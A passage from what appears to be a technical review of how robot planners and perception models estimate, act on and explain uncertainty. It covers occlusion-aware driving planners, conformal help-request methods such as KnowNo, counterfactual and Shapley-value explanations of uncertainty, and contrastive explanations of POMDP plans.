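Several driving planners handle blocked views in this way. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) models a pedestrian who may be behind an obstacle using the person's position, speed and habits, plus a hidden variable that is 1 if the person exists and 0 if not. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) uses a POMDP planner to slow the car smoothly beside a blocked roadside and leaves full braking to a separate emergency system. An engineer explaining a sudden stop by such a car would first have to find out which system had braked. According to *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026), Hubmann and colleagues made the planner account for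 what the car will be able to see later, and Gilhuly and colleagues chose paths for both safety and the information they yield.

On a real street, hitting a person is far more than 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly. If it were a million times as bad, a robot without a helper would have to stop whenever the chance of a person exceeded about one in a million. Nobody has enough held-out examples to check calibration at that level. Even a planner that ran 60,000 simulations per round would simulate a one-in-a-million event in only about 6% of rounds, unless it deliberately searched for that event.

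Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, raise this objection to sampling-based POMDP planners and replace the probability of a hidden road user with the set of positions and speeds that a hidden, rule-abiding vehicle could have. One branch of their planner's plan assumes that no hidden vehicle appears, and other branches keep a safe response ready in case one does. When the car sees that a stretch of road is empty, the planner rules out the hidden vehicles that would have been visible there, and the car can often speed up. In a simulated intersection, the method avoided collisions while driving less cautiously than a planner that ignores future observations. It assumes that the car perceives everything in view perfectly.

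Nyberg and colleagues cite three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which Waymo's driverless cars hit a car or cyclist hidden behind a bus, delivery truck or SUV. A car using their planner might slow down at such a spot without calculating the probability that someone is there. Explaining that a cyclist could have been behind the truck would then be faithful, but saying there was a 5% chance of one would be inventing a number.

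### A robot arm that looks again

*Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (Koh, Dinesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm built to fetch a named object, which may be hidden by a cover or missing. The researchers set the penalties for its actions by hand. The penalty is 0.004 for a look from the right, 0.005 for a closer look from above, and 0.160 for lifting the cover. For grasping, it is 0.008 plus a term that is mostly the probability of having the wrong object. The arm can also give up.

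In one simulated episode, the arm assigned the correct object a probability of 29% after the first view, 80% after a look from the right, and above 99.9% after a closer look. It then grasped. Under the researchers' formula, the penalty for grasping would have been about 0.74 after the first view, 0.26 after the second and 0.08 after the third, so the penalty for each extra look was small compared with the improvement.

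The costs only partly determined the arm's decision. A separate conformal rule allows a grasp only when exactly one suitable option passes a cut-off, and the arm usually cannot give up while it has unused views. Koh and colleagues changed the planner so that it predicted the same observations whatever the truth was, which meant a new view no longer had any predicted value. The arm still succeeded in 21 of 25 simulated episodes, compared with 19 for the full version and 12 for the best of the rival methods they had adapted. The difference between 21 and 19 means little with so few episodes. The altered arm presumably kept looking because its rules allowed nothing else. "It looked again because it expected to learn something" could therefore be a plausible but false explanation of the full version's behaviour too.

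On the physical arm, the researchers made the system report that a camera move had failed. In all five trials, the arm gave up even though the object was there. An operator who read "gave up: target not found" might conclude that the object was missing, when the arm had failed to get the view it needed.

### Asking when several options remain

A robot may be uncertain about what its user wants even when it perceives its surroundings clearly. If it is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it has to pick the right bowl or ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for such cases that many later systems have adopted or adapted.

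KnowNo plans with a large language model. The model writes four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five. A conformal cut-off, computed from held-out calibration examples as in the previous section, removes the unlikely ones. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot shows them to a person and asks which is right. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration examples, which took about 1.5 hours to label for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps.

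In a task with several steps, what the robot sees at each step depends on what it did before, so the steps are not interchangeable examples. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. A cut-off that admits the correct option where its probability is lowest also admits it at every other step, so the guarantee applies to the complete task, provided that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) still identifies this kind of assumption as the method's weak point in sequential settings.

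Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. They tuned Simple Set to make as many planning errors as KnowNo, so that the two would differ mainly in how often they asked for help. One robot sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which were only partly stated, and another handled objects in an office kitchen.

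| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | none |

KnowNo cut requests for help by 14 percentage points in both tests, and by as much as 24% at some success levels in simulation. It still asked for help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. Its guarantee assumes that the planner has a correct description of the objects, that the person answers truthfully, and that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. The last assumption did not always hold in the kitchen, where 87% of plans were correct but the robot completed only 76% of tasks.

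How often the planner asks a question depends on the model as well as the instruction. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that favored options D and E regardless of their content, plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the share of tasks in which the planner asked a question rose to 86%. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner so that the same conformal rule leaves fewer options on the list. The same instruction could therefore prompt a question before a model update but not after it.

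KnowNo sets its cut-off from a chosen error rate, without using costs. With the 35% minimum from the previous section's example, both labels stay on the list for the dark shape, so the robot asks, as it does under the cost rule. At 30% "person" and 70% "boxes", only "boxes" remains, and a robot using KnowNo's rule would drive on. With the costs above, driving on has an expected cost of 29.7, compared with 0.3 for asking. A 10% error rate may be reasonable for sorting toy food, but it counts hitting a person the same as any other error. Designers can account for costs by, for instance, having the robot choose the action whose worst result across the listed labels is least bad.

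### Later rules for when to ask

KnowNo responds to doubt only by asking a question, which does not help if the robot cannot do the task. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses the contents of the list to distinguish an unclear instruction from a task the robot cannot do. The robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and has a vision-language model compare the results with the instruction. The list can also include "none of the above". If one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm and later trains on that correction.

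The instruction "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" is ambiguous until the robot knows whether the user is left-handed. If the user then names the left hole but every movement the robot samples ends at the right hole, talking further won't help. When the robot sorted cups into bins, people had to intervene in about 6% of steps, counting each question as one step. With a method that called for help whenever several copies of the robot's model disagreed, people had to intervene in 16% of steps.

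Vision-language-action models generate movements rather than choosing from a short list of described steps. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trains a small network to predict when such a model needs help. The robot model π0-FAST outputs each short burst of movement as a series of coded symbols, and the network takes four uncertainty measures for each symbol as input. An expert labelled each step in 160 recorded attempts as needing help or not, depending on whether the movement contributed to the task.

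On attempts like those in training, INSIGHT classified 89% of steps correctly, compared with 48% for a conformal threshold on a single uncertainty score. Karli and colleagues had set the threshold to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help, and it met that target by catching 82% of them. However, only 32% of its requests for help were justified, compared with 80% for INSIGHT. The conformal guarantee covers only missed requests, and the score was too crude to avoid unnecessary ones. When the researchers moved objects around and added unfamiliar ones, INSIGHT caught only 43% of the steps that needed help.

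The labels also changed the timing of requests. In failing attempts, the version trained on the expert's step-by-step labels made its first request after 5.6 steps on average, compared with 7.9 for a version trained only on whether each attempt succeeded. However, the first version also made more unneeded requests in successful attempts, averaging 0.71 compared with 0.12 for the second. The first version's score is closer to an estimate of whether an expert would have marked the step, and neither version's score is the probability of something going wrong with a particular object.

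*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for asking from the results of whole tasks. Before each movement, the robot looks up similar expert demonstrations, and a small network predicts how much the planned movement differs from an expert's. If the predicted difference exceeds the threshold, the robot asks. A question early in a task changes everything that follows, so the effect of a threshold is hard to predict from single steps.

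They therefore try every candidate threshold on a set of complete tasks and count the failures. Suppose the robot may fail at most 20% of the time, and one threshold gives 10 failures in 100 runs. If the true failure rate were exactly 20%, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer failures would be 0.6%. To keep the overall risk of approving a bad threshold within 5% across five candidates, this chance must be below 1% for each, so the threshold passes. A threshold with 11 failures would be rejected because the corresponding chance is 1.3%. Among the thresholds that pass, the software picks the one that makes the robot ask the fewest questions.

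Liu and colleagues tested three robot models on four groups of simulated LIBERO tasks and met the target success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations, though the targets for the long tasks were low, at 35% or 40%. With π0-FAST, success rose from 63% without help to 72% with questions at 49% of decision points. The same number of questions at random moments gave 66%, so most of the gain came from the timing of the questions. The helper was another trained model, and a person overseeing more than 20 robots could not answer questions nearly that often.

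The robot adds the helper's corrections to its stored demonstrations, which changes its movements and its uncertainty scores. Liu and colleagues therefore recompute the threshold after each round. An investigator who uses the current threshold to explain a decision from last month may explain it wrongly, so the log has to record the threshold used for each decision.

### What the explanation has to state

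No agreed standard specifies what an explanation of such a decision must contain. The mechanisms above nevertheless suggest four items, since a change in any of the first three can change either the action or the right response to it, and the fourth shows how they combine:

1. the uncertainty estimate, in the form the system used
2. its source, meaning what the system was unsure about and why
3. the costs or threshold that turned the estimate into an action
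4. what would have changed the action

For the delivery robot, a complete explanation might read: "The robot asked for help because it estimated a 40% chance that the shape was a person. The parked van hid most of the shape. The robot asks for help whenever its estimate is between 0.3% and 70%. It would have driven on if a clear view had lowered the estimate below 0.3%, and it would have stopped if the helper had been too busy."

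Without the 40%, the explanation is consistent with any estimate from 0.3% to 70%. The helper cannot tell whether the robot had almost ruled out a person or had been close to stopping on its own, and an engineer could not use the case to check the robot's calibration. The explanation must also give the estimate that the system based its decision on. For the planner of Nyberg and colleagues, that estimate would be a set of possible positions, and for INSIGHT it would be the output of a second network.

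If the explanation doesn't mention the van, the same numbers would fit a person in a mascot costume standing in full view. The helper would not know where to look, and the engineer would not know which of the two problems to fix. The source of the uncertainty therefore matters even when it doesn't affect the action. In Yuan and colleagues' system it does, because it determines whether the robot asks a question or hands over control.

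The thresholds are easy to forget because they usually stay the same between decisions. Suppose an investigator compares two recordings of the same shape, both with an estimate of 40%. The robot asks a question in the first recording but stops in the second, which was made during the dinner rush. An investigator who doesn't know the penalty assigned to asking a question might look for a fault in the camera or the model, although each worked the same way both times. Knowing the penalties also makes it clear who is responsible for what. A 10% stopping threshold is the company's decision, and better perception would not correct it.

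The last item adds the least in the simple case, where anyone who has the estimate and the thresholds can work out that the robot would have driven on if the estimate had been below 0.3%. It becomes necessary when the robot plans ahead. If the robot edges forward at 40%, the estimate and the thresholds for going on, stopping and asking don't explain the move. The robot edged forward because the new view might have let it stop without asking the helper, and with no helper on duty it would have stopped at once. A reader might also assume that the robot would have driven on if the estimate had fallen to 2%, when it would still have asked.

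## Explaining where the uncertainty came from

The delivery robot's explanation for calling the helper included the words "the parked van hid most of the shape". The example gave the robot that fact. A real perception network outputs 40% for "person" and nothing about a van, so other software has to work out what in the input caused the uncertainty.

Methods that explain a prediction can miss the source of its uncertainty altogether. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a quantity whose average depends only on one input, X, and whose spread depends only on another, Z. A standard explanation of the predicted average attributes it entirely to X, although Z determines how far off the prediction is likely to be. Rain on a robot's lens could act like Z if it made the robot's best guess, "boxes",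 less reliable without changing it.

Two main types of methods explain the uncertainty itself. Counterfactual methods look for a similar input for which the model's uncertainty would be low. Attribution methods divide the uncertainty among parts of the input, such as pixels, sensors or measurements.

### A similar picture that would leave no doubt

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE). The method looks for the smallest change to an input that would make the model's prediction confident while keeping the input realistic.

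The difficult part is keeping the altered input realistic. Software could change every pixel of a handwritten digit in the direction that lowers the uncertainty fastest. The network would be confident about the resulting picture, but the picture would be noisy and wouldn't show people what was wrong with the original digit.

CLUE avoids this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on pictures of the same kind. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into a picture. Because the decoder has learned to produce pictures like those in its training data, a search through codes mostly passes through plausible pictures. The search minimizes

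L(z) = H(y | decode(z)) + d(decode(z), x₀)

where x₀ is the original picture, z is a code, H is the model's uncertainty about the decoded picture, and d is a penalty for differing from the original. It works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the original picture into a starting code.
2. The decoder turns the code into a picture, and the model's uncertainty about that picture is added to the penalty.
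3. The software adjusts the code slightly to lower the total, then repeats step 2, for at most 35 rounds.
4. The decoder produces the final picture, and the software highlights what differs from the original.

The penalty in the main experiments is a weighted sum of the absolute changes, which favors changing only a few features. A low weight produces an image for which the model's uncertainty is very low, but the image may look quite different from the original.

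CLUE might produce the same scene with a shoe at the bottom of the dark shape, and the highlighted patch would show the helper where evidence was missing. For the mascot, it would change the unfamiliar input to the nearest familiar one, probably a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, and highlight the costume.

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether people learn anything from such comparisons. In each question, participants saw one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, and predicted whether it would be certain about a third. The cases came from two tables, one on law students' performance and one on criminal reoffending. The survey had four versions, which differed only in how the certain case was chosen. Ten graduate students in machine learning answered 18 questions in each version.

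With cases generated by CLUE, the students correctly predicted the model's uncertainty 82% of the time. Accuracy was 62% both with cases that other people had picked as good matches and with cases picked at random. It was only 53% with cases made by following the steepest fall in uncertainty, so a bad explanation of uncertainty did worse than a random example. CLUE's lead is large for 180 answers per version. But the students had technical training and worked with tables of at most seven columns, and the survey did not test whether CLUE helps anyone make better decisions.

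The explanation also depends on a second model, the autoencoder. Antorán and colleagues found that a small autoencoder removes much of the uncertainty just by encoding and decoding a picture, because it cannot reproduce the odd details. The highlighted differences then show what the autoencoder could not reproduce, which may have little to do with why the classifier was unsure. A larger autoencoder reduced this problem on handwritten digits, but street scenes are much harder to reproduce.

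### Several answers to the same question

An ambiguous 7 can become a clear 7 or a clear 9, and either change would remove the doubt. For the robot, the dark shape could become a clear person or a clear stack of boxes. Showing only one of these pictures would be risky, because a helper who saw the version with the shoe might think the camera had recorded the shoe.

In *δ-CLUE*, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) run the search from many starting points and keep only codes within a chosen distance, δ, of the original. They tried it on the eight digits their network was most uncertain about. With a small δ, the answers usually all showed the same digit, while a larger δ produced a wider range of digits but also pictures less like the original.

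Many of the answers turned out to be near-duplicates. In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), the same three researchers therefore search for k answers together and add a reward for diversity, D:

L(z₁, …, zₖ) = average of L(zᵢ) − λ × D(z₁, …, zₖ)

With ten answers per input, a higher λ made the set more varied at a small cost in remaining uncertainty.

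CLUE was also slow, taking 4.68 seconds per digit. The same work introduced GLAM-CLUE, which learns a single shift for a whole group, such as all uncertain 4s, and adds it to the code of any new member. After about 18 seconds of training, this takes about 0.024 seconds per digit, roughly 200 times faster than CLUE. The shifted 4s were still classified as 4s in 98% of cases, compared with 87% for CLUE, which only lowers uncertainty, without targeting a particular digit.

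A robot could wait 0.024 seconds. However, the method requires the input's group, and the robot is asking for help because it can't determine whether to use the shift for people or the one for boxes. It could try both and show both results. A shared shift also describes what uncertain 4s usually lack, which may not be what this particular 4 lacks. Ley and colleagues hoped that the benefit to people would carry over from CLUE, but said that confirming it would take further human experiments.

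### Dividing the uncertainty among sensors

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Watson and colleagues treat the inputs as players and the uncertainty as the payoff. If v(S) is the uncertainty given only the inputs in the set S, and there are d inputs in total, the share of input j is

φ(j) = Σ over sets S without j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

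The last bracket is the change in uncertainty when j is added to the inputs already in S. The fraction weights these changes so that the result is their average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose that a robot uses a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its uncertainty about a shape is 1.0 bit with neither sensor, 0.8 bits with the camera alone, 0.5 with the lidar alone, and 0.2 with both. Two sensors can arrive in two orders:

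| Order of arrival | Change due to camera | Change due to lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, then lidar | 1.0 → 0.8, or −0.2 | 0.8 → 0.2, or −0.6 |
| Lidar, then camera | 0.5 → 0.2, or −0.3 | 1.0 → 0.5, or −0.5 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.55 |

The camera accounts for 0.25 bits of the reduction in uncertainty and the lidar for 0.55, which add up to the full 0.8. Averaging over the orders in which the sensors are added matters because the camera removes more uncertainty when the lidar is already included.

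The calculation shows how much certainty came from the two sensors, but it doesn't assign the remaining 0.2 bits of uncertainty to either of them, so a helper can't use it to find out which sensor caused that uncertainty.

Watson and colleagues use a different v(S) in their experiments, partly because most models cannot run with an input missing. The inputs in S keep their current readings, the others take readings from other cases, and v(S) is the model's average uncertainty over those combinations. The shares then add up to the difference between the current uncertainty and the usual uncertainty. Suppose the same robot's usual uncertainty is 0.10 bits. Its uncertainty averages 0.22 bits with the current camera picture and lidar readings from other scenes, and 0.06 bits with the current lidar reading and camera pictures from other scenes. With both current readings, its uncertainty is 0.20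 bits, as before.

The camera's share is the average of 0.22 − 0.10 and 0.20 − 0.06, or +0.13 bits. The lidar's is the average of 0.06 − 0.10 and 0.20 − 0.22, or −0.03 bits. So the camera picture made this scene more uncertain than usual, although the same picture reduced the uncertainty by 0.25 bits in the earlier calculation. Both results are correct, so an explanation that reads "camera: 0.13" needs to add "compared with a typical scene". This comparison is more useful to someone asking what was wrong.

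The uncertainty in v(S) can be the total entropy or either of its two parts, aleatoric and epistemic, so engineers can ask which sensor raised the epistemic part.

The number of sets doubles with each added input. With 40 inputs, there are more than 500 billion sets to consider for each share, so the software has to sample them. Borrowed readings can also create scenes that could not exist, such as today's camera picture of a van combined with yesterday's lidar reading of an open road. The model's uncertainty about such a scene may be meaningless. Watson and colleagues advise caution with attributions when a model has to extrapolate like this.

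The most direct test of the method used four small tables, including one of sonar readings, and added noise to one randomly chosen column of the test data. The altered column received large shares of the uncertainty, some positive and some negative. Other tests used film reviews, where one source of uncertainty was a sentence that called a film entertaining but "not Great Cinema", and handwritten digits, where the highlighted strokes were judged by eye.

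### Uncertainty about a path

A robot usually predicts where a person will be at several moments, and its uncertainty about the path can differ from its uncertainty about each position. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to be on the left or right of the pavement after one second, and again after two seconds. If the sides are independent, there are four equally likely paths and 2 bits of uncertainty. If a railing runs down the middle, the person stays on one side, so there are only two paths and 1 bit. The railing doesn't change the probabilities at either moment, so a method that attributes uncertainty one moment at a time gives the railing a share of zero.

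Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, correct this blind spot by calculating Shapley values for three versions of the uncertainty:

- the uncertainty about each output separately, as in Watson and colleagues' method
- the uncertainty about each output once the earlier ones are known
- the joint uncertainty about all the outputs

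An input's shares of the step-by-step uncertainty add up to its share of the joint uncertainty. The sum of its shares of the separate uncertainties, minus its joint share, measures how much the input makes the outputs depend on each other. If railings are rare, the robot's usual uncertainty in such places is close to 2 bits, so the railing's joint share is about −1 bit and it adds about 1 bit of dependence between the two moments.

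Koenen and colleagues tested the method on an artificial forecast with four outputs, where they knew what each input did. An input that affected only the links between outputs got zero in the separate calculation, as expected, and the largest negative share in the step-by-step calculation. They then applied the method to forecasts of bicycle rentals and electricity use. On one weekend day, the morning temperature reduced the overall uncertainty about rentals and strengthened the links between different times of day. They mention path prediction in autonomous systems only as a reason for the work.

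### How to tell a good attribution from a bad one

An attribution always produces a set of numbers, even when they are wrong, and nobody knows the true shares for a real picture. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, assembled eight metrics for five properties:

- Correctness: replacing the inputs with the largest shares should lower the uncertainty.
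- Consistency: repeating the calculation with different random numbers should give the same answer.
- Continuity: a slightly different input should have a similar attribution.
- Compactness: a few inputs should have most of the total.
- Conveyance: an input made deliberately abnormal should move up the ranking.

Schiller and colleagues applied these metrics to a method from *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024). The method explains the predictions of several networks separately and measures how much the explanations vary. If the networks disagree about how much acidity matters to a wine's quality, the method attributes a large share of the uncertainty to acidity. The theory requires the underlying explanations to be free of random sampling. Schiller and colleagues included SHAP and LIME, two well-known methods that use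 sampling, to test whether the metrics would detect the violation.

The data were a table of wines with 11 measurements each, and MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Integrated gradients, in the table below, is a method without random sampling that adds up how the output changes as the input moves from a neutral baseline to its real value. These are some of the scores with Monte Carlo dropout:

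| Metric | Integrated gradients, wine | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine | Integrated gradients, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between repeated runs (higher is better) | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 | 1.000 |
| Rise in rank of an abnormal input (higher is better) | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 | −0.339 |
| Change after a small change in input (lower is better) | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 | 0.000 |
| Removal test (lower is better) | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 | 0.749 |

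Two runs of SHAP on the same wine gave practically unrelated rankings, yet it had the best continuity score of any method. Anyone choosing by continuity alone would have picked it. The removal test, the metric closest to faithfulness, barely separated the unsuitable methods from the sound ones. (These results don't count against Watson and colleagues, who apply Shapley values to the uncertainty directly.)

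The rise in rank is the number of places gained divided by the original rank, so an input that moves from eighth to second scores 0.75. On the wines, integrated gradients passed this test easily. On the digits, the researchers inverted the colors of small patches, and those patches fell in the ranking on average with every method. Schiller and colleagues could not say whether the attributions or the test was at fault.

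The removal test has a known weakness, which is that blurring a patch or replacing a measurement can create an input unlike anything in the training data and so add new uncertainty while removing the old. Different attribution methods agreed well about which cases scored badly on this test for wines (rank correlation 0.82), but not for digits (0.04). A second metric for conveyance compares the attribution with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty spreads through the network, and its scores had almost no correlation with the rise in rank. Schiller and colleagues conclude that evaluators need several metrics. They tested only 100 cases in each of five rounds per dataset and did not ask any users.

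The conveyance test could transfer well to robots because engineers can create the fault themselves. For example, they could tape over part of a camera lens and check whether the share of uncertainty attributed to the camera rises.

### Attributions on spacecraft and cars

*Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (De Lucas Alvarez, Laux et al., 2026) does something similar with simulated faults in a spacecraft's sensors. The spacecraft measures its rotation with a gyroscope, which drifts, and two star trackers, which don't drift but are noisier and slower. A neural network compares their readings, predicts a correction for the gyroscope, and estimates how noisy that correction is. Five separately trained copies of the network provide an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

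The researchers added noise and vibration, extra gyroscope drift, and periods when a star tracker froze on its last value. Disagreement among the five networks clearly separated normal from faulty conditions. The noise estimate also rose with fault severity, but its values overlapped with those from normal operation.

Integrated gradients attributed the correction and the noise estimate to the sensors. As the faults raised the uncertainty, the attributions to each sensor stayed largely stable, so an engineer looking for the faulty sensor would probably have learned little from them. Disagreement among the networks was the better fault signal, but the attributions did not cover it.

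Camera images need a different kind of attribution, because a single pixel means little. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) looks for the regions that make a vision model unreliable, so that a vehicle can choose a suitable response without a person. The software first calculates a competency score by multiplying the probability that the image resembles the training data by the probability that the model's answer is right if it does. An image with a 30% chance of resembling the training data and a 90% chance of a right answer if it does would score 0.27. If the score is below a threshold, the software looks for the regions responsible.

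Of the five methods compared, two did best. One measures how strongly the score responds to small changes in each region. The other covers a region, has an autoencoder fill it in, and compares the result with the original. A region that the autoencoder fills in badly is probably unlike the model's training data. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) applies the same idea to medical data, using each measurement's reconstruction error as its share of the uncertainty.

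Pohland and Tomlin had people mark the parts of each test picture that did not appear in training, and both methods found those parts accurately and quickly. Looking for unfamiliar parts would work well for the mascot, because the autoencoder would fill in its costume with something more ordinary. It would work less well for the van. Vans are familiar, so the autoencoder might fill this one in almost perfectly, even though the van is the reason for the doubt.

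Researchers working on driving have mostly tried to identify which stage of the system is uncertain. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) separates perception uncertainty (about what the camera shows) from decision uncertainty (about what to do) in simulated and real driving. In one of its scenes, shadow and an obstructed view produce high perception uncertainty. In another, the picture is clear but the instruction mentions a traffic light that isn't there, which produces high decision uncertainty. When perception is poor, the system seeks a better view. This breakdown is coarser than assigning a share of the uncertainty to each sensor, but it directly indicates how to respond.

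There is much less evidence that CLUE and the entropy-based Shapley methods work on physical systems. The papers that introduced them report tests on tabular data, film reviews, time series and small images of digits and symbols.

### When to give no explanation

Antorán and colleagues argue that when a model is uncertain, software should explain the uncertainty rather than the prediction. An uncertain prediction may depend heavily on chance details of training, such as the random starting values, and so may any explanation of it.

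Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose a stricter rule for high epistemic uncertainty. The software withholds the usual explanation and displays a notice that the model lacks training for this case. If epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, it shows a counterfactual, which here is the nearest training example with a different label. If both are low, it lists the most important inputs.

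The evidence is stronger for choosing between kinds of explanation than for withholding them. On ten tabular datasets, cases with higher aleatoric uncertainty had closer counterfactuals, and the rank correlations between uncertainty and distance ranged from −0.45 to −0.89. However, the uncertainty estimate was based on neighboring examples and is high where examples of different classes lie close together, so the correlation partly follows from how uncertainty was estimated. With an estimate from an ensemble, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30.

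Lists of important inputs were generally less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was higher. Excluding the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty often made this pattern clearer. With the neighbor-based estimate, the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and instability rose from −0.31 to 0.52 on a wine dataset. But with the ensemble, the correlation fell on several datasets, such as from 0.56 to 0.17 on an iris dataset.

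Zhu and colleagues evaluate the withholding rule itself by reporting how many explanations it would remove at each threshold and giving one example from each of two datasets. One is a glass sample far from all the training data, and the other is an MNIST image whose counterfactual makes no sense. Each is the most uncertain case in its dataset, where the rule should work best. The examples don't show how many good explanations the rule would also remove, or where to set the threshold.

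In the mascot example, the rule is reasonable if it applies only to the prediction. The software should not explain why the model leaned towards "boxes", since the model had never learned about such costumes. The software can still explain why the robot called for help, because the high uncertainty caused the call.

### "The lidar return was weak"

Even an accurate attribution can trace uncertainty only as far back as the sensor reading, because that reading is the model's input. If a remote helper is told, "The lidar return was weak," the helper cannot act on that alone. The cause could be a dark coat, clean glass, distance or dirt on the sensor, and each calls for a different response.

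These messages are more useful to an engineer who sees many of them. If one robot's lidar adds uncertainty everywhere the robot goes, somebody should clean or replace the sensor. If every robot's lidar adds uncertainty at the same corner, there may be glass there.

A message about what would reduce the doubt would be more useful to the helper. At 40% "person", the robot's uncertainty is 0.97 bits. In the earlier example, edging forward has a 41% chance of raising the estimate to 95%, where the uncertainty is 0.29 bits, and a 59% chance of lowering it to 2%, where it is 0.14 bits. The expected uncertainty after the move is 0.41 × 0.29 + 0.59 × 0.14, or about 0.20 bits. If the robot says "The van is hiding the shape, and moving forward will probably show what it is", the helper can approve or reject the move.

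Expected uncertainty leaves out the costs, however, so it would favor the same move with no helper on duty, when the move is worthless.

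## Explaining why a planner chose one action over another

A helper who knows that the van caused the robot's uncertainty may still wonder why the robot asked for help instead of edging forward. The robot's planner made that choice by comparing the expected results of the available actions.

### What people ask robots

For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected 1,893 questions from 100 people. Participants watched short videos of household robots at work and read reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each video or report, they wrote four questions they would want the robot to answer and rated each question's importance from 1 to 5.

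The largest category of questions (21.4%) was about what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it put in a salad. Questions about its abilities (12.6%), how well the task had gone (10.7%) and why it had acted as it did (9.8%) followed. Only 77 questions, or about 4%, asked what the robot would do if something changed or went wrong. The researchers did not count questions about confidence separately. They seem to have put them in a leftover group of 14, which would make them less than 1% of the total. More people asked about uncertainty indirectly, such as by asking how the robot knew the food was ready.

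The low figure for confidence may be partly due to the videos, which came from public robot demonstrations and gave viewers little reason for doubt. People rated questions about potential problems, including what-if questions, as most important (4.01 on average) and why-questions as second to last (3.58).

About 28% of the why-questions named an alternative. One participant asked why the robot had thrown away the milk instead of asking first. A useful answer would give the robot's estimate that the milk was spoiled and the penalty it assigned to bothering its owner. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model may make up an answer if the robot hasn't recorded this information.

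### Comparing the choice with an alternative

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this action and not that one?" For a planner, software can compute it in four steps:

1. The user names an alternative.
2. The software evaluates both actions under the belief that the robot had when it chose.
3. It splits each expected result into parts that people recognize, such as collisions, delays and calls to the helper.
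4. It reports the largest differences.

Suppose the delivery robot estimates a 40% chance that the shape is a person and asks for help. The shape turns out to be boxes, and the operator asks why the robot didn't drive on. Driving on would have been harmless this time, but if the robot drove on in 100 situations that looked the same to it, it would hit about 40 people. The expected cost of driving on was 39.6, compared with 0.3 for asking for help.

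*Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) describes a search-and-rescue case with the same hindsight problem. A simulated robot searches a grid for a missing person, who is equally likely to be in any cell. It earns a reward of 500 for finding the person and 3 for visiting a place a rescuer wants checked. After the robot finds the person, the rescuer draws a path that visits the place first and then goes straight to the person. In that run, the rescuer's path would have earned 334, compared with the robot's 270.

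The software then evaluates both plans over every cell where the person could have been:

| | Robot's plan | Rescuer's path |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the person (worth 500) | 0.731 | 0.296 |
| Visiting the place (worth 3) | 0.036 | 0.684 |
| Expected reward | 365.6 | 150.1 |

The expected reward is the sum of each figure times its value, so for the robot's plan it is 500 × 0.731 + 3 × 0.036. Compared with the rescuer's path, the plan gains 217.5 from finding the person and loses 1.9 from visiting the place less. The breakdown also lets the rescuer correct the values it uses, for example by raising the place's value if they care more about it.

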